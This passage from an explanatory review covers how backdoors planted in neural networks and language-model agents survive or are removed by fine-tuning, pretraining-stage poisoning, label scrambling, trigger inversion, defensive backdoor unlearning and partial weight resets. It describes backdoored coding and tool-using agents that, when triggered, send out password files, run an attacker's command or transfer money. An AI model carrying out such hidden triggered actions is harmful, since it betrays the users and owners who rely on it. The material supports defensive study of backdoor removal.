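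How the researchers produced the behaviour made a large difference:

- **Instructions in the prompt.** The model received standing instructions to misbehave when the trigger appeared, and its weights did not change. Pirate training stopped the behaviour with no loss in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore instructions that never varied.
- **LoRA.** Backdoors trained into small added matrices were fragile. They became sturdier as the matrices grew, and approached the results of full-weight training.
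- **Full-weight training.** These backdoors were the sturdiest of the three. Pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before scores in mathematics fell by 10%.

Instructions survived pirate training better when they were added only at test time, so that the model could not learn to ignore them during training. But they failed when the models were trained to answer normally after being asked to talk like a pirate, which taught them to disregard instructions in general. The models' scores on mathematics and IFEval held up fairly well.

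Given these results, if a sophisticated method removes a backdoor that came from LoRA or a prompt, almost any training might have done the same. A fair test of the method therefore needs a comparison with something as crude as pirate training.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Some backdoors were hard to remove even when they had been trained in with LoRA, and others were easy to remove despite full-weight training. No clear rule emerged for which triggers or behaviours last longest, although behaviour that the user explicitly requested, such as mentioning cats, was harder to train away than behaviour tied to a hidden trigger.

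Several patterns from the first replication did not hold. Longer attack training and the SOAP optimiser no longer made a reliable difference, and model size had no consistent effect. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models resisted slightly better at one learning rate and no better at another. This comparison covered only two of the backdoors.

The researchers also tried the reverse, a model that misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password. The bad behaviour was easier to remove from this model. Their best guess is that the password examples kept the good behaviour readily available to the model, so training only had to bring it out.

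### The trade-off between ability and removal

Destroying a model also destroys its backdoor, so the researchers measured both capability and attack success at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Let $c$ be the checkpoint's MATH-500 score as a fraction of the model's score before the defender's training, and let $b$ be its attack success rate. The untreated model is at $(c, b) = (1, 1)$, and a destroyed one is at $(0, 0)$.

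A defender could reach every point between those two without any cleverness. If the original model answers a random fraction $p$ of requests and the destroyed model answers the rest, the combination scores

$$(c, b) = p\,(1, 1) + (1-p)\,(0, 0) = (p, p)$$

Giving up 10% of the model's ability in this way reduces the bad behaviour by 10%. A method is useful only if it does better than that, so that its points fall below the diagonal line. Similarly, a defender can mix any two checkpoints to reach any point on the straight line between them. The trade-off curve is therefore the lower edge of the region these mixtures cover, which is the least bad behaviour achievable at each level of ability.

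For the full-weight backdoors, pirate training removed only about a quarter of the bad behaviour on average, and the models lost about a tenth of their mathematical ability, which puts the result at roughly (0.90, 0.75). This is better than the diagonal, where both fall by the same proportion. A curve based on mathematics alone may also miss other damage, such as the failures to repeat text exactly.

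The curve overstates how well a real defender would do, because researchers draw it from the best checkpoints, and picking the best of several noisy measurements favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 50%, and researchers test each on 100 separate prompts. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the lowest of the ten will typically be about 42%.

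A real defender also could not choose when to stop this way, because measuring $b$ requires the trigger. They could stop after a fixed number of steps, or when ability had fallen by a set amount, but they would not know from either rule whether the backdoor had gone or had already come back. The researchers acknowledge both problems and argue that the main differences they found, such as the gap between LoRA and full-weight training, are too large for these problems to explain.

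### Training agents to write software

Alpaca prompts are a rather artificial test, since few companies fine-tune a good model on pirate-style responses written by another model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied something closer to commercial practice. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoor made the model send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They then trained the models as a customer might, first on 5,000 records of successful software repairs and then with reinforcement learning on further repair tasks.

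The table shows attack success rates in per cent, each measured on 100 triggered inputs:

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more here than training on ordinary answers did in most of the Llama models. The trigger was inside code and the harmful response was a command, so the training data was quite similar to the triggered inputs. Zhan and colleagues measured the overlap between the gradients of the backdoor's loss and those of the loss on similar harmless data. The overlap was negative in all three models, which means that a small training step on the harmless data would weaken the backdoor. It was least negative in the 7B model, where the backdoor survived best. That model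 also had the strongest backdoor to begin with, so either difference could explain why the backdoor survived better there.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the result. One likely reason is that its learning rate was a hundred times lower than in fine-tuning. The training was also on-policy, which tends to change behaviour less. When the trigger came at the first possible place in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 inputs, the increase could be due to chance.

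Zhan and colleagues then continued fine-tuning the 7B model. Another 3,100 updates on the same repair records lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near the end of that run, a further 800 updates on those records left it at 16%, whereas 3,100 updates on records the model had not seen lowered it to 2%. The new records probably mattered because the model had little error left to correct on the old ones. But the run on new records was also longer and used records of failed repairs, so the difference can't be attributed to their newness alone. Zhan and colleagues also did not check whether the model could still repair software as well afterwards.

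The results also depended on details of the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, some records appeared in more than one of the datasets, and fine-tuning left the backdoor at 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. In the 30B model, planting the backdoor reduced the share of test problems solved from about 34% to 7%. A careful customer would notice that decline, so this model is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could hide.

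A rate of 7% may also be too high for an agent that handles passwords, because an attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 52%.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* found that backdoors not designed to survive later training typically lost 50–70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning. However, attackers can optimise backdoors to survive. Defenders can also do more than continue ordinary training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that planting a known backdoor and then unlearning it usually erased an unknown one.

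### Whether recent behaviour is easier to wipe

In nearly all these experiments, researchers add the bad behaviour at the very end, after the model has acquired its abilities over months of training on trillions of words. This may be a flaw, because further training might remove whatever the model learned last. The experiments would then show how easily fine-tuning undoes earlier fine-tuning, but would provide little evidence about a disposition that had developed alongside the model's abilities. The same objection applies to emergent misalignment, which also comes from a late and narrow round of training.

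The study of the 15 backdoors included a test of whether harmless knowledge is easily forgotten just because it was learned recently. The 8B Llama model was trained on the MMLU test questions until it had learned the answers, and then given pirate training that changed all its weights. It forgot very little. At a slightly higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of what it had learned, so being recent was not enough to make the knowledge fragile.

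Much of the objection remains after this check. Memorising answers to multiple-choice questions is simple and may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave unchanged. A complex behaviour may depend on many weights working together, so damage to a few of them might disable it. The researchers considered teaching the model a complex skill, such as mathematics, and testing how well it lasted. They decided against it because training on another model's answers also harms mathematical ability in other ways, which would have made the result hard to interpret.

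Planting the behaviour during pretraining is a more direct approach. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when triggered by either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name.

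An attack counted as successful if any of the agent's 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate for the four-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Clean training after the fine-tuning stage therefore had almost no effect on the file-path backdoor and little effect on the rare-string one.

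The rates are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per input. If every attempt has the same probability $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1 - (1-q)^{32}$$

which reaches 93% when $q$ is only 8%. Attempts at different prompts will not all have the same probability, so this shows only how far 32 attempts can raise the figure.

Fine-tuning also made the backdoor visible. Before it, the models rarely produced the command because they had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives orders. Once harmless training had taught them that format, they could act on the association they had learned from the poisoned text. A test before fine-tuning would therefore have found little, and an owner who fine-tuned the model hoping to clean it could have activated the backdoor instead.

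This is the best evidence that an early backdoor can last, but it does not show that the backdoor lasted because it was planted early, since Hu and colleagues did not plant the same one late in training for comparison. The poisoned data came to about 100 million tokens, and most of the surviving behaviour appeared with one of the two triggers, although both had been in the models equally long. The largest model had only four billion parameters, and the success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at four billion.

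## Making a model forget on purpose

Ordinary further training weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, if at all. In induced forgetting, the owner deliberately trains the model to lose something, in a way that should also damage the backdoor, and restores or protects the abilities worth keeping. Since the owner usually doesn't know the trigger, the methods below each use a substitute: wrong labels on clean images, artificial images that imitate triggered ones, or a second backdoor that the owner plants.

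### Scrambling the labels

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, proposed making a classifier forget everything and then reteaching it only its proper task. Their method, SEAM, needs the suspect model and some clean examples with correct labels:

1. Give each example in a small clean set a wrong label, chosen at random.
2. Train the model on these examples, with new wrong labels for every pass, until its accuracy is close to guessing. For a task with ten classes, this means below 20%.
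3. Train it on a separate clean set with correct labels until it regains 97% of its original accuracy.

According to the drift formula, training on wrong labels should change old outputs far more than training on correct ones, because a good classifier has almost no error left on correct labels. Zhu and colleagues checked this on an image network with 92% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. They trained copies of it for one pass on 1,000 clean photographs, of which between 100 and 1,000 had wrong labels. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy fell and attack success fell slightly faster. Both were almost zero when every label was wrong.

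They also prove that, for a given set of images, random wrong labels make the model forget any hidden backdoor the most. But the labels maximise the error, and its effect on a trigger still depends on how much the trigger overlaps with clean images. In the two-weight model of a backdoor, training on clean inputs with wrong labels would change only $w_1$, and relearning would change it back, as happened with the pirate answers.

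The linear approximation behind the proof does not explain why the detour through wrong labels should help at all. Let $f$ be the model's original outputs on the clean images, $y$ the correct labels and $\tilde y$ the wrong ones. Let $A$ be the matrix that converts a required change in outputs into the smallest change in weights that produces it. If both steps used the same images and ran to completion, the total change in the weights would be

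$$\Delta\theta = A(\tilde y - f) + A(y - \tilde y) = A(y - f)$$

The wrong labels cancel, leaving exactly the result of plain fine-tuning. SEAM uses different images in the two steps, but they come from the same source, so the difference between them probably explains little of SEAM's advantage. The advantage more likely comes from changes to the network's internal features, which the approximation treats as fixed.

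Zhu and colleagues compared each layer of one network before and after the scrambling, and found that layers near the input had changed little while layers near the output had changed a lot. The network still extracted much the same features from a photograph but no longer connected them to the right label. Relearning therefore only had to rebuild that connection. A ResNet-18 that had gone through SEAM reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a recovery set a tenth the size of the full training set. Training from scratch gave 71.8% with that amount of data and 92.2% with the full set.

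Relearning doesn't rebuild the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, because the clean photographs contain no trigger. But the early features that detect the trigger may survive along with the useful ones, so Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM suppresses backdoors but doesn't completely remove them.

The results on ordinary backdoors were good. Across four image networks and three datasets, attack success fell from almost 100% to below 4%, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points. These tests used 0.1% as many examples as the original training set for the scrambling and 10% for the relearning. To compare methods, Zhu and colleagues combine the two rates into one score:

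$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{attack success rate after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SEAM scored 96% with the 10% recovery set and 85% with only 0.1%. Fine-tuning the last two layers on the larger set scored 44%. On thousands of models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, SEAM's average fidelity was 88–93% using clean data amounting to about 0.1% of the training set. Cleaning took less than a minute per model.

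The TrojAI models that classified text are weak evidence about today's language models. In two of the three text rounds, their makers froze the underlying language model and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the backdoor could only be in that classifier.

SEAM did worse when the backdoor relied on features that the ordinary task also used. The table gives results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a recovery set of 1%. This set is smaller than the one used for the main results, which may explain part of the difference.

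| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered training images keep their correct labels | 99.8 | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| Triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network | 99.1 | 21.6 | 90.9 |
| Accidental pattern that no one planted | 83.2 | 57.8 | 95.6 |

The accidental pattern came from the training images, so relearning from those images may have partly restored it. Relearning from images outside the training set lowered the pattern's success rate to 31.3%.

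The method also depends on clean recovery data. One triggered image in a recovery set of about 5,000 lowered average fidelity from 98% to 95%, and 50 triggered images lowered it to 65%.

How well SEAM works can depend on how much clean data is available. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) later tested it on a neural network that labels network traffic as harmless or as coming from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. The backdoor made the network classify botnet traffic as harmless. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and even 10% did not stop it completely.

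The attacker built the trigger from features important to the classifier, which probably increased its overlap with the ordinary task. Severi and colleagues also had to adapt SEAM from many labels to two, which may have weakened it. Their practical objection is that checking even 5% of the traffic records may be expensive, because it takes an expert to confirm that they are clean, whereas anyone can recognise a correctly labelled photograph of a dog.

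### What complete removal requires

The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SEAM, makes the idea of complete removal exact. Let $f_c$ be a model that never had a backdoor and $f_u$ the cleaned one. Unlearning is complete if

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x)$$

for every clean input and every triggered input. This is stricter than a low attack success rate. Suppose an attacker wants triggered dogs to be labelled as cats, and the cleaned model labels them as horses. The attack success rate is zero, but the unlearning is incomplete. The definition covers only outputs, though, so a model could satisfy it and still relearn the backdoor unusually fast.

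To find out what training would achieve this, Zhu and colleagues assume that the network is linear in its weights. Let $\Delta_b$ be the weight change that planted the backdoor and $\Delta_u$ the change made by unlearning. The cleaned model's output then differs from the never-poisoned model's by

$$f_u(x) - f_c(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot(\Delta_b + \Delta_u)$$

This has to be zero on both kinds of input. They also assume that planting the backdoor did not affect clean outputs, so $\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_b = 0$ on clean inputs. Unlearning must then also leave clean outputs unchanged, and cancel the attacker's change on triggered inputs. The simplest solution is $\Delta_u = -\Delta_b$. In the two-weight model, the never-poisoned weights are (1, 0) and planting the backdoor added (0, −3), so unlearning should add (0, 3).

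From this they derive two conditions on the training examples. Each example's gradient should be parallel to the backdoor's weight change, with training moving the weights in the opposite direction, and orthogonal to the weight change that taught the clean task. They call these conditions necessary, but the derivation shows only that reversing the backdoor's weight change is sufficient. Other updates could have the same effect on the outputs.

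Even a real triggered input can fail both conditions. In the two-weight model, the gradient for such an input is (1, 1), halfway between the backdoor's direction and the clean task's. Training on that input alone until the output is correct gives weights of (2.5, −1.5), which makes the clean output wrong and leaves half of the backdoor in place. Training on clean inputs at the same time leads to the correct weights, (1, 0). A practical method therefore needs clean examples as well as triggered ones, even when the owner knows the trigger.

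Both assumptions are doubtful for real networks. The image networks in the paper trained for 200 epochs, and nothing in that process keeps their gradients constant. The theory also puts the clean task first, so that the never-poisoned model can serve as the reference point, but a poisoned network usually learns the backdoor within a few epochs and the ordinary task more gradually. Reversing the order is harmless only if the tasks don't interfere, so the theory relies on the assumption that the backdoor and the clean task are orthogonal to justify its ordering.

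Some attacks, such as SIG and Narcissus, violate this assumption. They add their triggers only to training images that already have the attacker's target label, so the network learns the trigger together with the ordinary features of that class. Exactly reversing the planted weight change would still work in the linear model, but the owner does not know that change. An approximate reversal would also disturb the clean task, because the backdoor and the clean task now share directions.

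### Imitating the trigger

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a method called Blind Inversion–Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, or BI-BAU. It starts with the backdoored model and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Since the owner has no triggered images, the method makes substitutes by altering clean ones. A good substitute should get the attacker's label from the backdoored model and the correct label from a model that was never poisoned.

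The owner does not have a never-poisoned model either. The method therefore uses the partly cleaned model in its place, and improves the model and the substitute images in turns. This is the "blind inversion": it searches for an unknown input without knowing the model that links that input to its correct label. Each round has two steps:

1. The method searches for a small change to each clean photograph that makes the original backdoored model give the wrong label while the partly cleaned model still gives the right one. The search favours changes that move the photograph's internal features in the backdoor's estimated direction and roughly at right angles to its ordinary features.
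2. The model trains on the altered photographs with their correct labels, and on unaltered ones. A penalty like elastic weight consolidation holds in place the weights that matter for clean photographs, while another term rewards changes to the weights that matter for the altered ones.

The estimated direction is the difference between the final-layer weights of the original model and those of the partly cleaned one. If the owner knows the attacker's label, the search aims for it. Otherwise it accepts any wrong label, and this version had slightly lower attack success on average. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

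| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.0 | 88.1 | 99.7 | 1.1 |
| Refool (the trigger is a reflection) | 91.3 | 87.2 | 99.3 | 4.1 |
| SIG | 88.8 | 78.3 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 2.2 |
| Average of eight attacks | 89.9 | 85.6 | 99.6 | 1.4 |

The method stopped all of these attacks, but the loss of accuracy varied, as the theory predicts. Accuracy fell by two points with BadNets, whose trigger is fairly separate from the ordinary task, and by nine or ten points with Narcissus and SIG. Of the eight other defences compared, the one that blocked attacks best had an average attack success rate of 10% and an accuracy of 83.8%.

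Attackers can exploit this loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues built two backdoors by training the network to represent triggered images and ordinary images of the attacker's class in nearly the same way. BI-BAU still reduced the attacks' success rates from 81% and 92% to 2% and 10%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, and an owner might prefer to discard a model with such low accuracy.

About half of the roughly six points of accuracy that BI-BAU lost came from not knowing the trigger. In an idealised version, the owner has the real triggered images and trains on them with correct labels. Over ten attacks, this reduced average accuracy from 90.3% to 87.4% and left attack success at 0.4%. BI-BAU reduced accuracy to 84.2% and left attack success at 3.9%.

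Small differences between these figures may be due to chance. For Narcissus, attack success after cleaning was 2.2% in one set of results and 9.9% in another, even though both used the same network and the same version of the method.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the theory. In a test on four attacks, training on altered images without the extra terms already lowered average attack success to 5.3%. Adding those terms lowered it to 1.6% and reduced accuracy by one point. The terms had a much larger effect on how easily an attacker could reactivate the backdoor afterwards.

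BI-BAU also worked on a vision transformer and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but Zhu and colleagues have not adapted it to language models. The search relies on tiny changes to pixels, which have no direct equivalent in text because changing a word replaces it with a different one.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A method that suits language models better is to plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearn it. If the known and unknown backdoors depend on some of the same weights, unlearning one should weaken the other. Huang and colleagues tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, that used tools to handle files, email and bank accounts. Each experiment had three stages:

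1. The researchers planted backdoor A, which stands for the attacker's. For example, if the agent's instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik, the agent might transfer money to the attacker.
2. They planted backdoor B, the defender's, with a different trigger and a different harmful action.
3. They unlearned B by training on examples that contained its trigger and a harmless response.

The other triggers were a range of IP addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The agents also learned to announce a trigger with a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting on it. The researchers could therefore measure whether an agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it carried out the harmful action.

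Planting B was often enough to erase A. The outcomes after the second stage were:

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A erased | 56 |
| A rerouted | 19 |
| A partly survived | 10 |
| A persisted | 15 |
| B failed to take hold | 15 |
| Total | 115 |

The 56% erasure rate excludes the 15 experiments in which B failed to take hold. With those included, planting B erased A in 49% of attempts. A defender would at least notice such a failure, since they know B's trigger and can test it.

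"Rerouted" means the agent still recognised A's trigger but no longer carried out A's action. A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. This was more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations.

Backdoor A never persisted when the two triggers had the same type. Backdoors of the same type also shared an announcement phrase, so planting B probably replaced the action the agent had learned to take after that phrase. A defender does not know the type of the attacker's trigger, but could try to cover several likely types.

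The third stage, unlearning B, had two versions. In one, the agent learned to ignore B's trigger and complete the user's task, and A's attack success was then below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent learned to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the task, and A's attack success was then below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the second version continues to train the agent to recognise triggers.

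These counts probably overstate how well unlearning works. The 40 runs over-represent cases where planting B had already stopped A from persisting, so they don't show how often unlearning removes a backdoor that survived the second stage intact.

An attacker can make the defence harder by planting several backdoors. When the model had two to four, planting B erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or 36%. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly intact. Unlearning B still brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a test that favoured the defender, the researchers assumed they knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, which cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. Unlearning an IP-address trigger worked worst, and in one such case a request in French still caused a money transfer every time.

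The agents' ordinary performance changed little on average. The original Qwen3-8B had completed only 50–69% of the tasks, depending on the area.

How the attacker writes the training examples may matter more than any of these factors. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the planting of B with attack success rates of 54–77%, and planted them again using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked perfectly at first, but planting B erased four of the five. The overall rate of 56% may therefore reflect which model wrote the attack data.

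All the backdoors also came from the same procedure. The attacker's examples and the defender's had the same structure, and both taught the agent to announce a trigger before acting. A real attacker is unlikely to use the defender's format. The two backdoors would then have less in common, and unlearning one would probably do less damage to the other.

The main results also lack a comparison with an equal amount of harmless training. Training Llama models on pirate-style answers stopped many backdoors without any defensive backdoor, so further training of any kind may have caused some of these erasures.

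### Whether unlearning carries over to other triggers

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. It tested six Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models of one to eight billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The behaviours came in pairs: continuing in French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and replying "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

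To unlearn one backdoor, the model was trained for 20 steps on ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples. The text continued normally after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore it. A control model received the same kind of training without triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the control training left all eight backdoors working, so natural forgetting does not explain why backdoors were suppressed in the other runs. Unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. But unlearning the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every attempt to unlearn a different backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a more robust mechanism than those triggered by a change of style. Scores on three general tests stayed within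 about one point of the backdoored model's.

The drift formula suggests why the effect can be all or nothing. Suppose the training also includes enough clean text to keep ordinary outputs fixed. If unlearning B changes the output on B's trigger by $\delta_B$, the output on A's trigger changes by roughly

$$\delta_A \approx r\,\delta_B$$

where $r$ is the overlap between the two triggers' gradients, divided by the squared length of B's gradient, with the part due to ordinary content removed. With the numbers of the two-weight model, both triggered outputs start at −2 and unlearning raises B's by 3. If $r$ is 0.5, A's output rises to −0.5 and the attack still succeeds every time. If $r$ is 0.8, it rises to 0.4 and the attack always fails. The switch happens at an overlap of two thirds.

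Bouger and colleagues found a similar threshold in real models. They measured how much unlearning changed the activations (internal values) of each part of the network when the input contained A's trigger. Let $d_\ell^{A}$ be the average change in part $\ell$ after unlearning A itself, and $d_\ell^{B}$ the change after unlearning B. Their distance adds up the differences:

$$D = \sum_\ell \left| d_\ell^{B} - d_\ell^{A} \right|$$

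A small $D$ means that unlearning B affected each part of the processing of A's trigger about as much as unlearning A would have. A's attack success usually stayed high until $D$ fell below a critical value, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between $D$ and attack success was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

This correlation describes successful transfer well but does not explain why some pairs of backdoors share so much. Any training that stops A's behaviour has to change the activations on A's trigger, because activations produce the output. The distance also compares only the sizes of the changes, not their directions.

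The Gaperon models come closest to the case of a defender who plants a backdoor after the attacker has. Their developers inserted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the eight-billion-parameter model, unlearning the later lower-case backdoor also weakened the two from pretraining. This supports the idea of planting a known backdoor to weaken an older one, although the effect did not extend to every behaviour.

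In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the learning rate or the share of triggered examples also strengthened the effect on other backdoors. A defender could raise both, but with a greater risk of harming the model's ordinary abilities.

Nearly all the triggers had the same form, however, so the models may have learned a general rule to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive writing with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. These two backdoors had affected each other only weakly even when both triggers were words, so the test doesn't show whether the trigger's form matters. An owner also couldn't calculate $D$ for an unknown backdoor, because that requires inputs containing its trigger.

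## Partial resets followed by repair

According to the drift formula, further training can weaken a backdoor only if the training data overlap with the trigger. A partial reset does not need that overlap, because it moves some or all of a model's weights part of the way back towards random or zero values. This weakens everything the model has learned, including any backdoor the owner doesn't know about. The owner then repairs the model with harmless training, which should restore the useful abilities but not the backdoor.

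### Resets as a cure for lost plasticity

Researchers developed resets to counter loss of plasticity, not to remove malicious behaviour. A network that trains for a long time, or on changing data, can come to learn new material less well than a fresh network would. This is a separate problem from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a simple example. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs and then on all of them. Its accuracy on unseen photographs was 74.4%, compared with 78.0% for a network that trained on the full set from random weights. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 before the second round of training and adds a little random noise. If α is the fraction that shrinking takes away, the new weights are

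$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

This closed the gap, and the network still trained faster than one that started from scratch. Shrinking also does little immediate damage. In the simplest networks, it multiplies every output score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. The ResNet-18 lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking, and a plainer network lost accuracy only when α was above 0.4.

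In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell apart one pair of ImageNet classes after another. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. To prevent this, the researchers reset a tiny share of the least-used units (the individual values that a layer computes) at every training step by giving them new random weights. In a second test, a ResNet-18 learned 100 classes in groups of five and finished 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch. Shrink and perturb reduced this gap, and resetting units eliminated it.

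*AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown. One possible cause is the build-up of "dead" units, which output zero whatever the input. Kong (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, preserved plasticity by adding new units and pruning those that seemed dead. But *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) reports a network that kept its plasticity even though 49% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead. Plasticity loss may matter less outside the laboratory, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that it was less of a problem when the data changed gradually.

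The strength of a reset is hard to choose because, according to *FIRE*, mild resets fail to restore plasticity and strong ones erase useful knowledge. In its image experiments, resetting individual units worked poorly. A full reset made a 100-million-parameter language model perform worse than no reset, because the lost knowledge mattered more than the regained plasticity. An owner who wants to remove a backdoor faces a similar problem, since a reset strong enough to disable the backdoor may also erase abilities that the repair can't restore.

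### The two-weight backdoor after a reset

In the two-weight model, the weights are (1, −3), so the clean output is 1 and the triggered output is −2. Shrinking by a fraction α multiplies both weights, and therefore both outputs, by 1 − α. The triggered output becomes −2(1 − α), which is still negative for every α below 1, so shrinking alone brings both outputs closer to zero but never stops the attack.

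Repair on clean inputs then raises $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ where it is. The final triggered output is

$$1 - 3(1-\alpha) = 3\alpha - 2$$

which is positive only if α is greater than 2/3.

| α | Weights after shrinking | Triggered output after shrinking | Weights after repair | Triggered output after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | −2 | (1, −3) | −2 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −1.5) | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −0.5 |
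| 0.7 | (0.3, −0.9) | −0.6 | (1, −0.9) | +0.1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | +1 |

The attack still succeeds every time at α = 0.5 but always fails at α = 0.7. The partial reset produces a more lasting change than training on pirate-style answers did, because the trigger's weight stays smaller even after the clean output has returned to normal.

However, a residue of −0.9 remains, so an attacker would only have to lower $w_2$ by slightly more than 0.1 to make the triggered output negative again. The same attack on a model that never had the backdoor would need a change of more than 1. Judged by a relearning test, the reset has therefore removed only part of the backdoor.

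The threshold also depends on the strength of the backdoor. If the trigger's weight is −s, the reset works only when α exceeds 1 − 1/s. For s = 10, that means shrinking the weights by more than 90%. An owner who doesn't know the trigger won't know s, so they can't calculate the threshold.

Repair can strengthen what is left of a backdoor. Suppose a second layer multiplies the result by a shared weight $v$, which also starts at 1. Shrinking every weight by 70% reduces the trigger's contribution from −3 to 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.27. Clean training then raises both $v$ and $w_1$ to 1, because both affect the clean output. This increases the trigger's contribution from −0.27 to −0.9, even though the training included no triggered inputs.

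### Resetting part of every layer

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, replaced some weights completely instead of shrinking them all. Their method for image classifiers has three steps:

1. Copy the suspect model. The original becomes the teacher and the copy becomes the student.
2. Give a random selection of the student's weights new random values. In a ResNet-18, the share rises from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last large blocks, with 10% in the final layer. This resets about a fifth of all weights.
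3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images, which need no labels.

A backdoored model can serve as the teacher because the backdoor affects its outputs only when the trigger is present. The teacher's outputs on clean images are ordinary, so the student has nothing malicious to copy. For the same reason, an owner who tests the model only on ordinary images will not find the backdoor.

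The reset is essential to this method, because an unaltered copy would already match its teacher and have nothing to learn.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of backdoor, with 14 models for each. The defender had 2,500 clean images without labels, while ordinary fine-tuning used the same number of images with correct labels. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs.

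| Dataset and backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning with labels | Reset and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 99.9 / 92.8 | 9.7 / 92.6 | 3.0 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, triggered training images keep their correct labels | 99.6 / 94.5 | 97.1 / 93.5 | 1.8 / 93.2 |
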